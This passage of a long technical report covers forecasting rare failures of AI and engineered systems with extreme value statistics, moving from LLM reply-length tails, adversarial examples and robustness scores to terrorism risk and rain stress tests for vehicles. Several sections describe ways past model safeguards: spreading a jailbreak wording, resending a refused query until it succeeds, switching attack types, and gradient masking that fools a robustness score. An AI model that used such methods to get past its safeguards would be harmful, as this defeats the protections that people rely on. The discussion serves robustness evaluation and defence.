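These figures also show how a straight-line extrapolation of reply length could fail. The length exceeded by one reply in 100 is 232 tokens more than the length exceeded by one in ten, so a line through those two points predicts only about 800 tokens at one in 1,000. But about four replies in 1,000 run past 20,000 tokens, probably because the model has got stuck in a loop. An evaluation of 100 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such reply, in which case an analyst extrapolating from it would see no sign of the problem. RareTrap found these replies because the prompts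 that gave moderately long replies were close to the ones that caused loops. It may never find a failure if no nearby prompts produce a milder version of it.

The 0.4% probability applies to prompts that RareTrap generates, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The estimate also depends heavily on the surrogate. For one Nvidia model, the probability of an over-long reply was 55% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B did. Models can still be ranked if the surrogate is fixed. On the same prompts, the ten open models' probabilities ranged from about 0.1% to 100%.

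The method also worked on two commercial models. It estimated the probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which suggests that these prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary use. In all four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

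| Method | What the probability refers to | Main assumption or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Queries like those in the evaluation | The tail stays straight and the evaluation contains the worst kinds of query |
| Reweighted responses (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to one exact query | Access to the weights and an altered model that fails in the same ways |
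| Reweighted prompts (Wu and Hilton) | A precisely defined distribution of prompts | A known probability for every prompt |
| Sequential simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts generated with a surrogate model | Milder failures that lead to the severe ones |

Only the straight-line forecast is meant to predict what will happen with more queries than anyone has tested. A developer can apply it to a sample of real users' queries, which brings it closest to a forecast of deployment, but it then depends most heavily on the shape of the tail.

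### Checks against production traffic

No published study appears to have compared a straight-line forecast with the highest risk scores in production. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which has checked simpler forecasts against real traffic. Its pre-release simulations replay recent conversations, and a post on its alignment blog describes another test that used public data. OpenAI had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with estimates from at least 200,000 production conversations per model.

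This tests whether public conversations can stand in for private ones, but it involves no extrapolation. The 100,000 conversations are also too few to reveal the very rare behaviour the straight-line method is meant for.

A company with enough traffic could test such a forecast directly. Before release, it would forecast the risk score that one query in a million exceeds. It would then score ten million production queries, of which about ten should exceed that level. If the queries were independent, any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with the forecast, while a count of 100 would show that the forecast was far too low. Scoring the queries by the probability of a fixed sentence would take ten million passes through the model. Scoring them by sampling 100 responses to each would take a billion responses, although Jones and colleagues suggest avoiding most of that sampling by dropping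 queries whose first few responses show that they are unlikely to have the highest scores.

They also propose running the forecast continuously after release. As new queries arrive, the developer would refit the line and estimate how many more queries the model can answer before one is likely to exceed a chosen risk level. The developer would then check each day's forecast against the next day's highest scores.

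## Why forecasts from past conditions fail against an adversary

Comparing each day's forecast with the next day's highest scores would reveal a gradual change in users' queries, but it would give little warning of an attack. Someone can find a wording that defeats a model's safeguards and publish it the same day. Thousands of people may be using it by evening, even though the forecast was based on data that doesn't include it.

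### The argument from selection

A system's failure rate depends on $f(x)$, how often each condition $x$ occurs, and on $p(x)$, the chance of failure in that condition. A forecast based on past conditions can stay accurate despite some change in $f$, provided that the change is a natural shift, meaning one unrelated to $p$. A wetter climate, for example, brings more heavy rain to vehicles whether their cameras are good or bad.

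In an adversarial shift, an attacker chooses the conditions because the system fails in them. The attacker looks for an $x$ with a high $p(x)$ and produces it as often as they like, so the new $f$ depends on $p$. The failure rate can then rise to the highest $p$ among the conditions the attacker can find and produce, whatever the old $f$ was. For example, a prompt that made up one in 100 million of last year's queries can make up all of an attacker's queries this year.

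The argument holds only if the attacker can produce the condition, and some conditions are rare because they are hard to bring about. Nobody can make 144 mm/h of rain fall on a city, so the illustrative design-life level still applies to the rain itself. A saboteur could, however, spray water at one vehicle's cameras on a dry day. Other conditions, including most strange prompts, are rare only because nobody has had a reason to produce them. Typing a strange prompt takes no more effort than typing a common one.

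### Random noise and aimed changes

Even a perfect forecast of random conditions can be useless against an attacker. Suppose that random noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in an image. A classifier fails whenever the noise moves the image by more than $5\sigma$ in one particular direction. In any single direction, the noise moves the image by a normally distributed distance, also with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the chance of a failure is

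$$1-\Phi(5)\approx2.9\times10^{-7},$$

or about three in ten million. Among a billion noisy images, about 290 fail, and the largest move in the critical direction is about $6\sigma$. Suppose the developer forecasts both figures correctly.

The noise changes every value in the image, and for $n$ values the total length of the change is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so the length is about $388\sigma$, nearly all of it in directions that don't affect the classifier. An attacker who knows the critical direction can succeed every time with a change just over $5\sigma$ long, about 1/78 of the length of the noise. A change of that length in a random direction would typically move the image only about $0.013\sigma$ in the critical direction.

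The total length of the change would be a misleading severity variable here. It varies by only about 1% or less between noisy images, so a developer who recorded it would never see a value near $5\sigma$, and the successful attack would rank as milder than every recorded input.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general formula. If a flat boundary separates a classifier's errors from its correct answers, and it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image, the nearest error is at a distance of

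$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For most test images, attacks succeeded at distances close to this prediction, even though the boundaries of real classifiers aren't flat. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a classifier give a panda photograph one particular wrong label 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, less than a thousandth of the length of the noise.

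A flat boundary is the best case. Ford and colleagues use a theorem that holds for every classifier. If the classifier fails on a share $\mu$ of noisy images, at least half of all noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result, also for any model, for data on the surface of a sphere. Making failures in noise rarer therefore does little to stop an attacker. Even if only one noisy image in a trillion fails, at least half of all noisy images are within about $7\sigma$ of an error.

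The theorem gives a maximum distance to the nearest error but no minimum. A classifier can have a region of errors that is right next to an image but too small for random noise to hit. Random testing can therefore prove that a system is vulnerable to attack, but not that it is safe.

### Between nature and attack

Many systems meet conditions somewhere between the weather and a determined attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot answers a million queries a day. A hundred users ask for the same dangerous information, and each request has a 0.001 chance of getting it. If everyone asks once, the chatbot gives 0.1 harmful answers a day on average. If each user keeps asking until they succeed or have made 1,000 attempts, each has a chance of

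$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63,$$

and about 63 of them succeed. The repeated requests add only about 6% to the traffic, but they multiply the harmful answers by more than 600.

Users can get past a model's refusals without knowing anything about the model, by resending the same query until it succeeds. The developer can still use the measured probability $p$ that a query succeeds on a single attempt to calculate the effect of limiting repeats. With a limit of ten attempts, each user's chance of success falls to about 1%.

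Deliberate attacks can also be predictable for a while. If many people copy prompts from the same public collections at a steady rate, those prompts are part of the distribution of queries, and the developer can sample them and extrapolate. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to such "non-adaptive adversaries" and acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

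Even an accurate record of attackers' past behaviour can be badly misleading once they respond to the defence. Suppose four types of attack make up 99% of attempts, a fifth makes up 1%, and all five work equally well. Blocking the four common types would stop 99% of the successful attacks if nobody changed method, but it may stop none if everyone can switch to the fifth.

Extrapolation still works when the attacker can choose among natural conditions but can't make them worse. A saboteur who wants to strike when a vehicle's cameras work poorly might wait for the heaviest storm of the year. With the illustrative rainfall parameters, that storm has an even chance of exceeding 53 mm/h and a 1% chance of exceeding 128 mm/h.

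Extreme value statistics can also forecast how far one particular search will get. If an automated attack starts from random points, its results are draws from a fixed distribution, and the best of 100 runs gives some information about the best of 10,000. Jones and colleagues relied on this when they used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries. Such a forecast does not apply to a better search method that someone invents later. They point out that searching without forecasting can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input.

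### A robustness score from extreme value theory

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied extreme value theory directly to attacks. Its score, CLEVER, estimates a size below which no change to an image can alter a classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for its chosen label minus its score for some other label. To make the classifier choose the other label, an attacker has to bring $g$ down to zero. If $g$ can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no change to the original image $x_0$ shorter than $g(x_0)/L$ can succeed. For example, if $g(x_0) = 3$ and $L = 10$, no change shorter than 0.3 can make the classifier choose the other label.

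$L$, the steepest slope anywhere near the image, is hard to find. The researchers measured the slope at 1,024 random points around the image, kept the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted an extreme value distribution with a negative $\xi$ to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as $L$. The distribution passed a test of fit for nearly every image.

A good fit did not guarantee a valid score. A valid lower limit cannot exceed the size of a change that has already fooled the classifier. For two large image networks, the score stayed within this limit on at least 96% of images, but for a third network it was too high on up to 25%. On some smaller networks, even the average score was higher than the average size of a successful attack. For one simple, undefended network, the average score for the easiest wrong label was 0.60, while attacks succeeded at an average distance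 of 0.26.

Random sampling may explain part of this. In thousands of dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so nearly all points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 are about 5 units from its centre. The strongest attacks on the large networks succeeded at average distances below 1, where the method would have taken almost no measurements.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the CLEVER score can also fail completely. His example rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, which barely affects the network's answers and leaves it just as vulnerable. But the output is flat between levels, so almost every random point has a slope of zero, and the score is very high. No choice of distribution could correct this, because the sampled slopes contain no information about the jumps between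 levels.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also gives a version that replaces the jumps with very steep ramps, narrow enough for random points to miss. He adds that rounding errors in a computer can accidentally have a similar effect, and that a user with a high score, which is only an estimate of a bound, cannot tell whether this has happened.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied within months in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can calculate the slopes as if it were absent. They tested this on 100 images with a 121-layer network. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average score was 0.36 without either step, 0.26 with coarse rounding of the colours and 0.28 with image compression, so neither step produced a falsely high score.

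The reply answers Goodfellow's example only when the designer knows what is hiding the slopes, and Goodfellow had already accepted that the score might be reasonable in that case. His objection that the score can fail unnoticed still stands, and the reply does not explain the earlier scores that exceeded the size of successful attacks.

### How researchers measure robustness now

Developers who need a guarantee now have better options than CLEVER. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews methods for limiting how fast a network's output can change. It lists extreme value theory among the ways to estimate this rate and separately discusses certified robustness, which relies on proven limits.

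Formal verification tools aim to prove that no change within a stated range can alter a network's answer, so the result does not depend on a sample of points. In 2018, according to CLEVER's creators, verifying a network with a few hundred neurons on a single input could take hours. The field now has an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle.

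A proof applies only to the inputs in its specification. A developer can specify every image change below a certain size, but specifying every way to phrase a dangerous request is much harder. Language model developers therefore rely heavily on trying to break their models.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attacks can make a system look more robust than it is, and presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack programs by how well they reveal a model's worst-case weaknesses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites studies that broke more than 50 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. It expects fewer such checks on language models, because attacking them takes much more computing power. *Position* (2025) argues that progress has been slow even against small changes to inputs, and that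 robustness in language models is harder to define, achieve and measure.

Extreme value theory can still help detect suspicious inputs. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, measure how far each training image lies from others of its class in a network's internal representation. They fit an extreme value distribution to the largest distances, and the classifier gives no label to any new image whose distance is too large. This use suits the theory better than forecasting attacks does, because the distribution is fitted to ordinary images that no attacker chose.

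The researchers prove that, with a probability the user sets, an altered training image that fools the classifier either gets rejected or contains a change above a minimum size. That minimum is smaller, and the guarantee weaker, when the network's output changes more sharply with its input. In tests on a standard set of small images, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of attacks also rejected about 54% of genuine images. A simpler detector that used similar distances without an extreme value fit did equally well.

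### Heavy tails in terrorism and cyber losses

Terrorism seems to contradict the argument from selection. Terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences, yet the sizes of their attacks follow a regular pattern. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the number of deaths fits a heavy tail with $\xi$ of about 0.7.

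"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" examines how surprising the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was. That attack killed 2,749 people in the paper's data, and the next largest killed about 500. The paper leaves out the 2001 attack and fits several tail models to the rest. It estimates the chance of at least one attack that large in the 40 years of data at between 11% and 35%, depending on the model. It then forecasts the chance of another between 2012 and 2021.

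| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (about the 2007 level) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of tail does. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people averaged about 8%. The distribution of attack sizes was fairly steady, but there was no way to forecast from the record how many attacks people would decide to carry out, so Clauset and Woodard used three scenarios for that number.

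According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), other statisticians questioned the method's assumption that terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard accept that this assumption is unlikely to hold over long periods, but consider it justified for the whole world over several decades.

A stable worldwide pattern of attacks is also little help in estimating the risk to any one target. Suppose 100 similar buildings suffer ten attacks a year between them, so each is attacked once every ten years on average. If the owners of 99 buildings hire guards, all ten attacks may move to the last one. The total number of attacks and the distribution of their sizes stay the same, but that building is attacked a hundred times as often, although nothing about it has changed. Clauset and Woodard say their method doesn't account for who attacks, where they attack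 or what anyone does to prevent it.

Losses from cyberattacks also have heavy tails, and an insurer with thousands of clients can use the distribution of losses to set premiums. This works only if the clients don't all suffer losses at once. Clauset and Woodard suggest that the worldwide pattern in terrorism may arise because local conflicts are roughly independent, but companies that run the same software are less independent because they share its flaws. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. A prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat them all, so a model with a billion users is closer to a single target than to a worldwide population of separate ones.

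### Attack probabilities that depend on the defence

American security agencies have often calculated the risk of an attack by multiplying its probability, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, including about the defender's analysis.

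Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a forecast. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking may avoid the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might try whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

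Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of two types of attack by skilled and unskilled attackers.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, the success rate roughly doubles within each group. A developer who ranks types of attack prompt by their past success rates could make the same mistake.

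Attackers can also research their options before choosing one. In another invented example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people at a different site. The defender can protect one site heavily, reducing deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, reducing deaths at either to 200,000. A defender using a standard analysis would predict attack B and protect only that site. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance they will learn that it won't and switch to A. Protecting both sites then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B's site.

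The standard analysis would be right to protect only B if the attacker's research could barely change the odds. Brown and Cox argue that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all plausible attack probabilities. In this example that means protecting both sites, because a successful attack on an unprotected one would kill a million people.

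## Setting the range of a stress test

For natural conditions, a forecast can show how far a stress test should extend. The maker of the illustrative vehicle, with its invented record of 40 storms in ten years, could set the stress-test range in five steps:

1. Fix the lifetime, the fleet and the tolerated chance of exceedance. Suppose the maker chooses ten years, vehicles that all work in one city, and 5%.
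2. Compute the design-life level, which is about 144 mm/h.
3. Add an allowance for uncertainty. The delta method gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 240 mm/h.
4. Compare the result with physical limits, and with any limit the operator places on the system's use.
5. Test across the whole range, then keep going until the vehicle fails or the equipment reaches its maximum.

The maker has to test at every intensity because light rain may cause more failures in total than cloudbursts do. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of runs at one intensity, the maker needs about 300 runs without a failure. Runs beyond the range show what happens if the forecast is too low. A low forecast does little harm if the cameras lose visibility gradually between 144 and 200 mm/h, but it could be fatal if they lose all visibility at 150 mm/h.

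### Which level should bind

The vehicle has a 5% chance of meeting rain above 144 mm/h only if the fitted curve is right. With everything else unchanged, the chance is about 18% if $\xi$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and about 0.3% if $\xi$ is 0. If $\xi$ is equally likely to be −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3, which is roughly the uncertainty that remains after fitting the curve to 40 storms, the maker has to raise the limit to about 200 mm/h to keep the overall chance at 5%.

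This averaged level best fits the maker's stated tolerance. The upper confidence limit of 240 mm/h suits a more cautious regulator, but it comes from the delta method, whose upper limits are too low far more often than they should be. Profile likelihood gives roughly 500 mm/h for the same limit.

The choice also affects who bears the consequences of a mistake. A range that is too short saves the maker money but leaves passengers and pedestrians with most of the risk. If the range is too long, the maker pays for tests and hardware, and customers pay higher prices or wait longer for the service. A maker choosing alone therefore has a reason to prefer 144 mm/h.

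In a test that covers rain up to 240 mm/h, the maker could require the vehicle to drive normally only up to 144 mm/h and to stop safely in anything heavier. Stopping safely is an easier task, so the maker can test it over a much wider range.

### Return periods in engineering and finance

*§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires main safety functions to withstand any environmental load with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. The chance of a load exceeding this 10,000-year level over 30 years is about 0.3%, compared with 26% for a 100-year level. In the illustrative rainfall example, the 10,000-year level is about 256 mm/h.

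*Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* reports that the 100-year level is nevertheless widely used for design, and recommends estimating it from at least 20 to 30 years of data. Engineers have often had less. Bloemsma (1994) says North Sea design conditions are typically 100-year values estimated from perhaps 5 or 25 years of measurements or reconstructed weather.

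Two engineers can also use the same return period and arrive at different wave heights, because the return period doesn't determine the method of estimating them. In Standards Norway's *LOADS JIP and NORSOK N-003*, a committee reviewing the Norwegian standard for loads on offshore structures still accepts a method that uses all sea states, but thinks one based on exceedances may be preferable.

Banks use stress tests to supplement value at risk, the loss that an investment has a given small probability of exceeding over a set period. *Stress-Testing* (Longin, 1998) uses extreme value theory to calculate the size of a currency movement from its probability, and vice versa.

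A maker whose test equipment has a fixed maximum can run the calculation in reverse to find the chance that the vehicle will meet worse conditions in use. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a Japanese test site that offers rain of up to 80 mm/h and a German one that reaches about 104 mm/h. With the illustrative parameters, the vehicle has a 71% chance of meeting rain above 80 mm/h in ten years and a 28% chance for rain above 104 mm/h.

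*From value at risk to stress testing* (Longin, 2000) describes two versions of the method. One extrapolates the total loss on a whole position. The other breaks the position down into risk factors, such as separate exchange rates, and needs a model of how their extremes occur together. AI developers can similarly extrapolate a single margin to failure, or use separate records of conditions such as rain and fog and work out how often they coincide.

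### What driving standards and UN rules ask

According to Xia and colleagues, the international driving standards ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 require tests to specify road, traffic and environmental conditions, with weather, visibility and road surface as key elements. Under ISO 21448, rain counts as a condition that can push sensors past their performance limits. Xia and colleagues report that artificial rain tests still lack unified specifications, and that rain intensity differs between sites and studies.

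A 2021 UN regulation on automated lane keeping comes closer to requiring a forecast. Under it, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that the regulation does not quantify either term.

Under one proposal, a situation is foreseeable if its severity is below a level that driving situations exceed at a chosen rate per hour. The data came from 20 drivers who spent 63 hours on a fixed route and met a braking vehicle ahead 1,300 times. Severity was that vehicle's average deceleration. A generalized Pareto fit to the highest 10% of decelerations gave $\xi=0.051$, with limits of 2.34 m/s² at one exceedance per 10 hours and 3.36 m/s² at one per 100 hours.

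De Gelder and Op den Camp recognise that both rates are far too high for a vehicle's lifetime, but they went no lower because they consider about $1/\epsilon$ hours of data necessary for a rate of $\epsilon$ per hour. Some other researchers define the foreseeable range as the middle 99% of situations. With 20.6 braking vehicles an hour, that range would leave out about one every five hours.

Their fit also shows why physical limits matter. Suppose a car drives 400 hours a year for ten years and its maker tolerates a 5% chance of exceedance. Extending the fitted curve gives a design-life level of about 7.1 m/s². If $\xi$ were at the top of its 95% interval, about 0.23, the level would be about 25 m/s², two and a half times the strongest braking assumed in the Chalmers studies, 9.82 m/s². The maker can test up to about 10 m/s² whatever the value of $\xi$, because deceleration beyond what the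 brakes allow would mean a collision, which needs a separate test.

A developer can sometimes limit how extreme a condition gets. If a chatbot ends every conversation after 200 turns, tests of up to 200 turns cover the whole range of lengths, and nobody has to estimate the tail.

The UN's newest rules put less weight on fixed limits. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker has to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric.

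A session report quoted alongside UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The accompanying global technical regulation, proposed in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world tests. A design-life level could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the maker would have to justify the 5% and the ten years as well as the 144 mm/h.

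### Separate limits and joint extremes

If a maker sets separate limits for rain, fog and glare, each with a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that at least one will be exceeded is about 14% if the three are independent. Separate limits also don't show how severe a combination of the three to test.

Suppose, for example, that half of the illustrative storms peak at night, one in 50 peaks while a low sun shines into the cameras, and the intensities follow the same distribution in each case. The maker can then calculate a design-life level for each combination of storm and lighting by counting only the storms that peak in that lighting.

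| Condition | Storms in ten years | 5% design-life level |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at any time | 40 | 144 mm/h |
| Rain at night | 20 | 128 mm/h |
| Rain with low sun | 0.8 | 68 mm/h |

Halving the number of storms lowers the level by only 16 mm/h, so a test in darkness needs rain almost as heavy as a test in daylight. Testing 144 mm/h in direct low sun would cover conditions far rarer than the tolerated risk requires.

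When both conditions vary in severity, the answer depends on whether their extremes coincide. Let $x_q$ and $y_q$ be the levels that two severity variables $X$ and $Y$ each stay below with probability $q$. Their tail dependence is

$$\chi=\lim_{q\to1}P(Y>y_q\mid X>x_q).$$

If $\chi=0.3$, both variables exceed their one-in-1,000 levels in about one hour out of every 3,300, compared with one in a million if they are independent.

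The ordinary correlation coefficient cannot replace $\chi$. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that $Y$ exceeds its one-in-1,000 level when $X$ does is about 5%. That chance falls to about 0.4% at the one-in-a-million level and to zero in the limit. For other pairs with the same correlation, it can stay high however extreme the level.

Offshore engineers often describe combinations of conditions with an environmental contour, a curve through pairs that are about equally extreme. One common method converts the two variables into independent standard normal variables and draws a circle around the origin. For a probability of one in 1,000, the radius is 3.09, because a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 about once in 1,000 draws. Converting the circle back into the original units gives the contour. The table shows the point on the contour where both conditions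 are equally rare.

| Dependence between the conditions | How rare each condition is at that point |
|---|---|
| Independent | one in 69 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | one in 270 |
| Always extreme together | one in 1,000 |

Testing two independent conditions together at their one-in-1,000 levels is too severe, but testing each alone misses the combination in which both are at their one-in-69 levels. The maker has to test several points along the contour because it does not show which combination is hardest for the cameras. A contour that assumes Gaussian dependence can also be too mild if the real extremes occur together more often than it implies.

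Norwegian practice with storm surges shows how large the difference can be. Lian's *Bølgekamhøyder beregnet i henhold til gjeldende NORSOK* lists surges for 14 locations. At one, the 10,000-year surge is 105 cm, but the "associated" surge, the smaller value used with extreme waves, is 20 cm. At another, the figures are 246 cm and 90 cm. Adding the separate extremes of surge and waves would overstate the water level at both locations, by very different amounts.

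### Compound weather in simulation

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested combinations of weather directly in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. They used five image-recognition models to detect the sign and required the models' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

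The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction to make 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more severe weather and other obstructions. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect on recognition.

However, several of the most striking failures had other causes. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the models reached the required confidence only within 13.55 m in clear weather and at about 12.55 m on a rainy night. They failed the test even in clear weather, and the rainy night made little difference. Scenarios with an altered sign separate the causes better. At the stopping distance, confidence was about 0.40 both in clear weather and with a low sun ahead, but about 0.02 with dense fog and a low sun.

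The tests in rain were also too lenient. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a wet road can nearly double the stopping distance, from about 26 to 51 m, but they used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario. Rain makes the sign harder to recognise and requires the car to recognise it sooner, so a stress test that changes only the image underestimates the risk.

The simulator sets rain and fog as percentages with no physical unit, so 67% rain can't be matched to a rate such as 30 or 144 mm/h. The study therefore finds damaging combinations without showing how often a vehicle would meet them. Its limited road tests also produced late recognition when a pedestrian partly hid the sign, but they did not check the weather effects.

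Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five weather variables at three levels each make 243 combinations, and at ten levels each they make 100,000. Vassilev and colleagues suggest random sampling or a search guided by the worst results so far. Testers could also use a forecast of joint extremes to rule out combinations too rare to matter.

### When 50 mm/h is really 31

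A rainfall forecast is useful for setting a test only if the test can produce rain that heavy. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the German site, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. If the shortfall at the highest setting also applied at 144 mm/h, the maker's test would produce only about 90 mm/h. The illustrative vehicle has a 50% chance of meeting heavier rain than that within ten years, instead of the intended 5%.

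Rain from nozzles also differs from natural rain in ways that intensity does not measure. Many of its drops are small and slow, and its strength varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues measured 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 m area under a single "drizzle" setting. For each path through the area, they calculated an equivalent natural intensity, giving more weight to points where the drops' sizes and speeds looked realistic.

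The equivalents ranged from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h, so one car could face rain 2.4 times as heavy as another in the same test. The two paths with the heaviest rain had the least realistic drops. Xia and colleagues preferred two paths with equivalents of 8.3 and 11.5 mm/h, where the rain was steadier and a lidar's view of a dummy pedestrian was closer to its view in natural rain.

Unrealistic raindrops can reverse the result of a test. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar detected fewer points on a target as the rain got heavier, but the number rose somewhat at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the rise to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray.

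Such checks are hardest at the intensities that matter most. The natural rain that Xia and colleagues used for comparison reached only 20 mm/h, a seventh of the illustrative design-life level of 144 mm/h. At a French site, a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h, which is still below that level. To test at higher intensities, the maker would have to rely on computer simulation or stronger equipment, without natural measurements to check either.

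### Tests that need no tail estimate

A developer can also start from the system and ask how much conditions would have to change before it became unsafe. *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calculates the smallest change to a dataset that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level. The change can alter the inputs themselves, make some of them more common, or both. A setting determines how much each kind of change counts toward the total size.

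The vehicle invented earlier has one failure per million driving hours from light rain and one per ten million from rain above 100 mm/h. Its failure rate doubles if light rain grows from 10% to 21% of driving time. It also doubles if the extreme rain becomes 12 times as common, rising from 0.001% to 0.012%. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Blanchet and colleagues use, the change in extreme rain is about 280 times smaller than the change in light rain. The calculation therefore gives a reason to examine the tail, but it doesn't estimate the tail, so a forecast is needed to judge whether a twelvefold increase could happen.

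The developer can instead state which changes are plausible and find the worst result among them. Thams, Oberst and Sontag do this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* for changes in the process that generates the data. In their example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. With no limit on how testing policy can change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. This worst case is useless because no hospital would do this, so the developer has to set bounds on the change.

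A forecast can supply them. Suppose the maker decides that the illustrative storm rate could rise from 4 to as much as 8 a year and the scale $\sigma$ from 12 to as much as 15 mm/h. If both reach these limits, storms above 100 mm/h become about 4.3 times as frequent. This increase alone would raise the failure rate by about 30%. Doubling the failure rate would take a twelvefold increase in these storms.

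Thams and colleagues' method evaluates each change by reweighting the existing data. It can make a recorded cloudburst count ten times, but it can't create one heavier than any on record. The maker still needs a forecast and physical tests for rain heavier than that. The worst-case calculation is more useful for changes that no one could predict from weather records, such as a new mix of roads or customers.

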